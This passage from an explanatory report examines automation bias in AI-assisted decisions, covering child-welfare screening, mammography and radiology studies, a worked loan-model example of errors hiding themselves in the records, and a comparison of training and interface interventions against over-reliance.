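The protection was also incomplete. Workers still investigated most of the calls that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, and they showed little sign of correcting for overestimates on calls below the highest scores. An unnecessary investigation burdens the family and may take an investigator away from another child, since the county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it had no capacity for more.

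Nobody assigned the faulty scores at random, so the affected calls may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed. But the workers were deciding about real children, which no laboratory experiment can reproduce.

### Wrong suggestions in medicine

Radiologists have years of training and can examine the same image as the model, which might help them resist bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

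| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| High | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the two before it, assuming they describe the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the main set. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), scored about the same, and the others scored lower. They disagreed with about a fifth of the right suggestions and still got most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong, so their main problem was telling good suggestions from bad ones.

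Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Everyone had suggestions throughout, so the results don't show how many of those mammograms they would have read correctly without one. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the system and made it wrong on 12 of 40 cases. The first 10 suggestions were correct and would usually have matched a competent radiologist's own reading, which gave competent radiologists good reason to trust the system even if nobody told them it had been right.

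A 2026 study from the University of Nottingham compared mammogram reading with and without a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 10 readers examined mammograms without AI, then again with it at least a few weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from the same team, describes 10 readers from Britain's national screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience.

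The 60 test cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (about 10) when reading alone and 39% (between five and six) with the tool. Readers using the tool also looked at fewer points per second and for slightly less time at each, which fits the idea that they searched less carefully when it marked nothing suspicious.

The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 normal mammograms where the tool had marked something suspicious, readers cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. In one of these cases, 6 of the 10 readers raised a false alarm on their own, but 2 did so after seeing the tool's marks, which had suspicion scores of 35% or less. A radiologist can examine a marked area and reject it, but has no reason to look again when the tool misses a cancer.

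The order of the readings could also explain the results, since the readings with AI always came second. If readers had become more reluctant to call women back for tests by then, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking results make automation bias more plausible, but the differences were small (0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47), and there were only 10 readers.

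Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the most experienced. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, apparently by three people, and all the AI's errors were false alarms, which the Nottingham readers also handled well.

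Familiarity with AI may help less than job experience. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians' decisions with and without AI predictions. With predictions, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool, and by 9 points among the 78 who had. This small gap may not be due to familiarity, because clinicians who choose such tools, or work where they are common, may differ in other ways.

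Researchers deliberately included many errors in these experiments, so the results show the effects of wrong advice, not whether AI does more harm than good. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. The people who can benefit most from advice may therefore also be the least able to reject it when it is wrong.

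*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies of tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and prescribing drugs, which found that wrong computer advice raised the chance of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. If doctors would be wrong in 20% of cases on their own, they would be wrong in about 25% with the wrong advice. This effect is much smaller than in the mammography experiments, but it could still harm many patients if a hospital used a faulty tool every day.

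### When radiologists and AI disagree

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists and over 1,000 diagnoses during ten months and more than 500 hours in a large American teaching hospital. The radiologists used AI in their normal work, without planted errors. Three departments used AI tools to look for lung and breast cancer and to estimate the maturity of children's bones. Radiologists had to form their own opinion before opening the AI's result, and none of the tools gave reasons.

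In all three departments, radiologists disagreed with their tool in most of the cases the researchers observed. The tools had performed about as well as radiologists in published studies, but this didn't help a radiologist decide whether she or the tool was right about a particular patient. Each department handled the problem differently.

Lung radiologists investigated their disagreements with the tool. When it circled a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the scan and compared it with older scans. One doctor examined three areas that only the tool had marked, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Radiologists in this department regularly changed their minds this way, and they valued the tool because it sometimes found things they agreed, on a second look, that they had missed.

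Breast radiologists mostly dismissed the tool's extra marks after a quick look. They saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. After years of seeing the tool mark harmless tissue, they believed that checking the marks was a waste of time. They would also still recommend a biopsy for a worrying area that the tool had not marked.

Estimating bone age should have been the easiest task. Radiologists compared an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. But the tool gave estimates such as 11 years and 8 months, and the radiologists didn't know how it could be so precise. When its estimate differed from theirs, they looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, learned nothing new and usually kept their own estimate.

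Lung radiologists seem to have had the best substitute for outcome feedback, because a detailed scan let them check each of the tool's marks against further evidence. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that time pressure, the richness of the images and whether the tool reduced doctors' uncertainty may all have influenced whether doctors investigated. The study covered only three departments, which differed in all of these ways, so it is impossible to tell from it which mattered most. But it shows that professionals can learn something from disagreeing with a tool without knowing the final outcome, if they have the time and something new to look at.

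A second look at the scan is a limited test, however, because if the doctor and the tool both miss a tumour hidden behind a rib, there is no disagreement to investigate. One lung radiologist said that when he and the tool both found nothing, he felt "very comfortable" reporting that there was nothing to find. His comfort is justified only to the extent that he and the tool would miss different tumours.

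It is also unclear which department relied on its tool appropriately. The researchers could not tell whether ignoring the breast tool led to better or worse treatment, because they didn't have full information about patients' later health. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague then judged it benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient a second visit, but the colleague's judgment was not a confirmed outcome either.

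The breast radiologists' scepticism seems to contradict the mammography experiments, where readers were too easily swayed. The hospital's radiologists had used their tool for years and had seen it mark a lot of harmless tissue, while those in the 2023 experiment used an unfamiliar system whose first 10 suggestions were correct. Both groups may have formed a general opinion of their tool from past cases and applied that opinion to cases where it did not fit.

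### How a wrong prediction can hide its own mistakes

Radiologists can at least look at an image again. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a loan officer reviewing a prediction of default has no better access to the future than the model does. They also warn that past discrimination can leave lenders with poor data on some groups, which may lead them to refuse applicants who would have repaid. Such mistakes can persist if loan officers expect the same outcome that the model predicts.

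Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications a year, 800 from people with long credit histories and 200 from recent immigrants with short ones. In both groups, 90% would repay. The bank's model predicts this correctly for the first group, but it has little data on immigrants and puts their chance of repaying at 70%. The bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 80%.

Loan officers can overrule the model, but they also think immigrants are risky. They approve all 800 people with long histories and only the 10 immigrants they consider exceptionally reliable. Of these 810 borrowers, 729 repay, including 9 of the 10 immigrants. The other 190 immigrants get no loan, although 171 of them would have repaid.

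The model's apparent accuracy depends on what the bank does about the people it refused. In the table, a recommendation is right if it was to lend to someone who would repay or to refuse someone who would not.

| Cases counted | Recommendations right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who got a loan | 721 of 810 | 89% |
| Everyone, assuming those refused would have defaulted | 911 of 1,000 | 91% |
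| Everyone, using what would really have happened | 740 of 1,000 | 74% |

The bank can calculate the first two figures but not the third. Its officers also agreed with 190 of the model's 200 recommendations to refuse, which a manager could easily mistake for independent confirmation that the model was right.

The 10 loans to immigrants are the only evidence against the model, and 10 is too few to prove much. If each borrower's chance of repaying really were 70%, at least 9 of the 10 would still repay about 15% of the time. The officers could also say that they had picked the best applicants. If they had lent to 100 immigrants chosen at random, about 90 would have repaid, far more than the 70 the model predicted. The bank would then have had good reason to suspect a mistake after one round of loans.

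Retraining the model could make things worse. If the bank records every applicant it refused as having defaulted, its data will show that 9 of 200 immigrants repaid. A new model trained on these records might put an immigrant's chance of repaying at about 5%, which would give the bank even less reason to lend to the next immigrant who applies. The records would match the original model's predictions because those predictions influenced whom the bank refused.

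The bank example is hypothetical, and field studies support only parts of it. The University of Texas measured its admissions model against the decisions of a committee that could see the model's scores. In Allegheny County, investigators could open a case only after someone had decided to send them. The hospital's radiologists worked without full knowledge of how their patients fared. None of these studies observed staff and a model making the same mistake about a group without the records showing it. That part is an inference from how the records are produced.

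The child-welfare study also shows how the cycle can break. When workers overruled a score that was too low, an investigator visited the family, and the county got information it would have missed by following the score. The bank learned almost nothing because its loan officers rarely overruled the model.

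## Which training and interface changes reduce over-reliance?

Telling the bank's loan officers to be sceptical of their model might have led them to reject good advice as well as bad. Suppose a user and a model disagree on 100 yes/no cases, and the model is right on 60 of them. If the user switches to the model's answer on a random half, she accepts 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and gets 50 cases correct in total. If a warning makes her switch on only a random quarter, she accepts 15 right answers and 10 wrong ones, which halves her over-reliance but lowers her total to 45.

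A training method or new interface works only if it both reduces over-reliance and helps people tell right advice from wrong advice.

### Teaching people about their own ability

An overconfident user assumes a good model is wrong whenever it disagrees with her, so showing her that she makes mistakes might help. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested such a tutorial in a judge-advisor study with 249 people, who received advice from an AI while answering difficult multiple-choice questions about the logic of short passages.

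Participants answered six questions, then four practice questions, then six more. The AI was right on four of the six in each main set and on two of the four practice questions. About half of the participants saw the right answer after each practice question and, if they had answered wrong, an explanation of their mistake. The others did the same practice without seeing the answers. After each main set, everyone estimated how many they had got right.

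In the first set, people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated it correctly. He and colleagues conclude that overconfidence leads to under-reliance, but under-reliance could also lead people to overestimate their score. The AI was usually more accurate than the participants, so people who ignored it tended to get low scores, and the lower a person's score, the more likely their estimate was too high.

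The table shows how the tutorial group's scores changed, leaving out people whose first estimate was exactly right.

| First estimate | People | Correct before tutorial | Correct after tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 50 | 46% | 51% |
| Too low | 37 | 73% | 55% |

The improvement in the top row was not significant, but the drop in the bottom row was. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made people who had underestimated themselves feel superior to the AI. Luck is a simpler explanation, because people who do worse than they expected on six questions have often been unlucky, and those who do better have often been lucky. Both groups would probably have moved towards the overall average of 57% without the tutorial.

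Luck may also explain some of the apparent improvement in self-assessment. The average error in these people's estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but the analysis excluded everyone whose first estimate was perfect and could only get worse.

Comparing people who saw the practice answers with people who didn't avoids this problem. On the last six questions, He and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in accuracy or reliance. The tutorial may have helped some people and harmed others, as the researchers believe, but the experiment gives little reason to think it made people better at judging advice. The tutorial also took a lot of work to prepare, because the researchers had to write an explanation for every answer option by hand.

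### Teaching people about the model

Teaching people where a model tends to fail could help them judge its advice. He and colleagues report that in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022), a brief lesson on how a model's performance can vary between different kinds of data reduced over-reliance on the model for cases unlike its training data. He and colleagues also quote a more cautious conclusion, that tutorials in an appropriate form can help "some people".

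This kind of lesson is promising because it gives people a reason to treat some cases differently. In the earlier example, a user who knew which cases were rare could overrule the model on those alone, without any outcome feedback. But rare cases can be hard to recognise. An admissions officer can easily spot a foreign qualification, but she may not realise that the model was trained on few applicants with a particular mix of courses. If she distrusts the model whenever a file looks unusual, she may reject a lot of good advice.

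A simpler form of training is to explain what an accuracy figure means. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to judge 10 loan applications with advice from a system. One group saw only the advice, a second also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read that figure with a comparison, such as the system being about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast. The system was right on 7 of the 10 applications.

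Neither the figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how much people relied on the system. People who read a comparison got 48% of the applications right, compared with 55% for those who saw the figure alone and 54% for those who saw neither. A second experiment showed each of 248 people comparisons from different fields, in case opinions of weather forecasts or train services had distorted the first result, but the comparisons still didn't help.

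Stated accuracies of 60% and 70% also made little difference in the speed-dating experiments. He and colleagues suspect that their participants understood the figure but overestimated their own ability. In a pilot study, people working alone were right on only 20% of the hard applications, far worse than guessing. They badly needed advice on those applications but couldn't identify them from a single accuracy figure.

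### Letting people look for the model's mistakes

*To Err Is AI!* describes a more active lesson, in which users debug a model. In the study, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They worked through two sets of 10 reviews with advice from a model that was right on 8 in each set, and they could see which words had most influenced its predictions.

Between the two sets, 177 participants examined eight of the model's predictions. They corrected the highlighted words they thought the model had misread and judged whether each prediction was right. They then learned the answer and which corrections they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback. The researchers hoped this debugging would teach people when to trust the model, but those who did it performed slightly worse afterwards.

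| Measure | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 38% | 30% |
| Wrong advice resisted | 64% | 61% |
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |

The researchers suggest that seeing the model's weaknesses early made people less willing to use it. In the group that started with the model's wrong predictions, the share of the model's correct advice that people followed fell from 43% to 29%. However, changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the groups, including the one that did no debugging. Some of the decline may therefore have come from tiredness, since the session took 51 minutes on average. Both before and after debugging, people thought the model was right on about 6 reviews out of 10, when it was right on 8.

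These participants were already rejecting most of the model's right advice, so they probably didn't need practice at finding its faults. The practice cases also made the model look worse than it was, because it got half of them wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time would get at least half of eight random cases wrong only about 6% of the time. Anyone who thought the cases were typical had good reason to trust the model less.

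Practice cases with answers should therefore contain mistakes about as often as the model really makes them, or come with a warning that they contain more. Practice can change how much people rely on a model. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, seeing the answers made students much less likely to follow an assistant that had always been wrong. But a few cases mostly teach people how good a model is overall. To learn where it fails, they need several examples of each kind of case with known answers, and a university has those answers only for the applicants it admitted.

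### Making people think first

If people over-rely on models to save effort, stopping them from accepting an answer immediately may help. Features that do this are called cognitive forcing functions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. According to He and colleagues, the study had three designs, in which people had to request the advice, answer before seeing it, or wait for it to appear. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But Ghosh and colleagues note that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

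Requiring people to answer before they see advice doesn't prevent all over-reliance, since many participants in judge-advisor studies still follow wrong advice after answering first. It may also increase under-reliance, because people tend to discount advice that conflicts with their own answer.

A waiting period adds time to every case, even when the advice is right. Suppose a reviewer has 400 files, the model is wrong on 40 of them, and a 30-second wait on each file leads her to catch 10 more of its mistakes. The waits add up to 200 minutes, or 20 minutes for each additional mistake caught. That would be worthwhile if a mistake could lose an applicant a university place, but not if the model were only sorting holiday photographs.

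Ghosh and colleagues tested whether forcing people to think also works when an AI produces a long piece of writing. Assistants often show the steps they plan to take, giving users a chance to spot a bad approach. The researchers asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

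After rating how ready the plan and draft were to use, some people had to identify an assumption behind at least one step. Others had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote a review of it. Accepting a faulty plan or draft counted as over-reliance, and rejecting a sound one counted as under-reliance. The researchers do not describe giving people feedback on whether their judgements were correct.

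Over-reliance was lowest among people who looked for assumptions and highest among those who considered what-if questions. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that did no exercise. Under-reliance did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The exercises may therefore have had little effect compared with no exercise. The tests also treated several reviews by the same person as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

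A second analysis, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. Ghosh and colleagues report that looking for assumptions cut the odds of an accurate review by 55% compared with doing no exercise. But this analysis ranks the four groups in the reverse order of the raw results. It also implies that people did better on the faulty plans, when they did worse.

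The most likely explanation is that the analysis predicted *inaccurate* reviews and the researchers reported the result backwards. If so, the result is evidence that looking for assumptions helped. Until someone confirms this, it is hard to say whether the exercise improved people's reviews.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how looking for the AI's assumptions might help. One participant skimmed a draft without knowing what to check, then looked for assumptions and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that was missing from the source document. Many participants went back to the source while answering the prompts, which gave them new evidence that they would not have got just by waiting. Looking for assumptions didn't noticeably add to the overall mental effort of the tasks, although a few people found it redundant or annoying.

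### Asking for a second opinion

People who can't learn the outcome can still ask someone else. Suppose a user is right on 70% of yes/no cases, a model on 80% and a colleague on 75%, and their mistakes are independent. In 200 cases, the user and the model will disagree on about 76, and the model will be right on about 48 of those. If the user asks the colleague to settle each disagreement, the colleague will be right on about 57.

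| Policy | Right when they agree (124 cases) | Right when they disagree (76 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her own answer | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Always follow the model | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| Ask a colleague about disagreements | 112 | 57 | 169 |

The colleague is less accurate than the model, but asking him helps her tell its right answers from its wrong ones. She adopts 75% of the model's right advice and rejects 75% of its wrong advice, and she needs his help only on the 38% of cases where she and the model disagree. Asking him doesn't catch the 12 cases where she and the model make the same mistake, because she doesn't consult him when they agree.

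A second opinion can also correct a mistaken view of her own ability. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be the accuracies of the user, the model and the colleague, and let *D* be twice the rate at which two of them agree, minus one. If their errors are independent, *D* for the user and the model is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), and the other pairs follow the same pattern. If all three do better than chance, she can therefore work out the model's accuracy from

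(2*q* − 1)² = *D*(user, model) × *D*(model, colleague) / *D*(user, colleague).

In the example, the three agreement rates are 62%, 65% and 60%, so *D* is 0.24, 0.30 and 0.20. The right-hand side is 0.36, which makes *q* 80%. Unlike the earlier formula, this one doesn't require her to know her own accuracy. But she would need a lot of cases, since the standard error of *q* would be about 3 percentage points even after all three had judged 1,000.

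This depends on the colleague's mistakes being independent of the model's. If he looks at the model's answer first and always repeats it, she is back to 160 right answers, and the model looks better than it is. Working in pairs did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator, where both people could rely on the same automated aid. A second language model may also share the first one's mistakes. The best person to ask is therefore someone who hasn't seen the model's answer and has different information.

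### Auditing a random sample

An organisation can recover some of the missing feedback by auditing a random sample of cases to find out what happens in them. The sample has to include cases whose outcomes its normal decisions would hide. A bank, for example, would have to lend to some randomly chosen applicants the model recommends refusing.

Suppose the organisation wants to know whether a model is 70% or 85% accurate, with a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other. The approximate number of cases it needs is

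*n* = [1.645 × (√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.85 − 0.7)]²,

which is about 80. It could then treat the model as 85% accurate if it gets at least 63 of the 80 right.

Judging the model by how often it agrees with the user would take much longer than an audit. If a user is right 70% of the time and her errors are independent of the model's, she would agree with a 70% accurate model on 58% of cases and with an 85% accurate model on 64%. She would need about 710 cases to distinguish these agreement rates with the same confidence. An audit also works if she misjudges her own accuracy or shares the model's mistakes.

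The main drawback is the harm done by acting against the model's advice when it is right. If the bank lends to 80 people the model would refuse, 68 will default if the model is right about 85% of them, and 56 if it is right about 70%. The audit therefore does more harm the better the model is. The bank could limit its losses by making these loans small, but a university can't offer part of a degree place, and randomising some medical decisions would be unacceptable.

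An audit also doesn't make outcomes arrive sooner. A university could ask experts to review the files instead of waiting, but that would measure how often the model's predictions match the judgments of experts, who may make the same mistakes.

How an organisation reports an audit affects whether it helps people reject the model's advice in the right cases. If the report gives separate figures for different kinds of case, people could use them to decide when to overrule the model. If a kind of case makes up 10% of the total, a simple random sample would need about 800 cases to include 80 of them. The organisation could audit fewer cases by sampling the rare kinds more heavily and reporting their results separately.

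### Matching the model's confidence to the user's

Developers can change the model instead of training users. A calibrated confidence score is correct on average, but it can still mislead someone who combines it with her own judgement. Suppose a model gives 200 applicants a 60% chance of succeeding at university and another 200 an 80% chance. An admissions officer feels doubtful about some applicants in each group and confident about the rest.

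| Model's score | Succeed when she is doubtful | Succeed when she is confident | Succeed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55 of 100 (55%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| 80% | 16 of 40 (40%) | 144 of 160 (90%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, but among the applicants she doubts, those with the higher score are less likely to succeed. This could happen if she only doubts a strong-looking file when she has noticed something serious that isn't in the model's data, such as a suspicious reference. If she wants to admit everyone who is more likely than not to succeed, she should admit the applicants she doubts who score 60% and reject those who score 80%. Few people would guess this without seeing the outcomes.

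Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study models that avoid this problem. Let *h* be the person's confidence in a positive outcome and *b* the model's. The two are perfectly aligned if raising either or both never lowers the true chance of that outcome:

P(positive | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(positive | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′.

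With perfect alignment, the officer's best rule is to use one cut-off for the model's score at each level of her own confidence, and admit everyone above it. With 4 levels of human confidence and 13 possible scores, she has to learn 4 cut-offs instead of what to do in each of 52 combinations.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues use regret to measure how hard this is to learn. Regret is the total payoff a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. Let *H* be the number of levels of human confidence, *B* the number of possible scores and *T* the number of decisions. Without alignment, for every learning method there are some problems on which regret grows at least as fast as √(*H* × *B* × *T*). With perfect alignment, their method's regret grows no faster than √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), however many scores the model gives. We can't work out from these growth rates how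 many cases a person would need.

The researchers then ran learning algorithms on data from two earlier experiments, in which people had predicted the results of a card game or classified things such as paintings and city photographs. On seven of the eight datasets, algorithms that assumed alignment had less regret than one that did not, even though the alignment was imperfect. The exception was a task about people's incomes, where a higher score from the model often didn't mean a higher chance of a positive outcome. Alignment can therefore make the problem easier for an algorithm, but the experiments did not test whether it helps people learn faster.

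More importantly for people without feedback, the theory assumes that the learner sees every outcome, whatever she decides. This is realistic for a doctor who starts antibiotics before a laboratory result arrives, but not for a bank deciding on loans. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment helps when some outcomes are missing. A loan officer who knew that a model was aligned with her could safely treat a higher score as a good sign, but she still couldn't learn where to put the cut-offs. Developers also need outcomes to check or improve the alignment.

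### Letting users correct the model

Some systems let users correct a model's predictions, and may retrain the model on those corrections. People often call this "feedback", but it is very different from outcome feedback. When an admissions officer changes a score from 3 to 4, the developers learn what she thinks of the applicant, but she doesn't find out whether she was right.

If a model is trained on a user's corrections, its predictions will probably match the user's judgments more often, even where the corrections are wrong. This increase in agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the model is accurate.

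Correcting a model's output can lower people's trust in it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this. In the first, people reviewed a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some only said whether its answers were right, while others also adjusted the boxes. Those who adjusted the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate. Whether people believed the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

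The other two experiments used a system that identified the topic of a text, and people could change its list of the most relevant words. Which words are most relevant is partly a matter of opinion, and changing the list had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. The accuracy of this system and the photograph system stayed the same, but people in every group thought the topic system became more accurate over time, while everyone in the photograph experiment thought theirs became less accurate.

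Honeycutt and colleagues expected adjusting words to feel more like tailoring a system to one's own views than fixing its errors. That may explain the difference, although the tasks also differed in other ways. The photograph result suggests that people remember errors better when they fix them, which could reduce over-reliance on a bad model but increase under-reliance on a good one. However, lower trust doesn't always mean lower reliance. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it.

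### How the interventions compare

The entries for second opinions and audits come from the calculations above, and the others come from the studies. "Unclear" means there is too little evidence to judge the effect.

| Intervention | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial on one's own mistakes | No significant average effect | No significant average effect | On 4 practice cases |
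| Lesson on where models fail | Lower on unfamiliar cases | Unclear | Unclear |
| Comparison to explain accuracy | No significant effect | No significant effect | None described in the test |
| Debugging a model | Slightly higher afterwards, cause uncertain | Higher afterwards, cause uncertain | On 8 practice cases |
| Requesting advice, answering first or waiting | Lower | Unclear | Unclear |
| Looking for assumptions in a plan | Lower than with what-if questions, but not clearly lower than with no prompt | No significant effect | None described |
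| What-if questions about a plan | No significant effect compared with no prompt | No significant effect | None described |
| Independent second opinion | Lower than always following the model | Lower than always keeping one's own answer | Not needed |
| Random audit | Lower if it reveals where the model fails | Lower if it reveals where the model does well | On audited cases |
| Aligned confidence scores | Not tested on people | Not tested on people | Assumed for every case |
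| Correcting the model | Unclear, though trust fell in the photograph task | Unclear | None from the corrections themselves |
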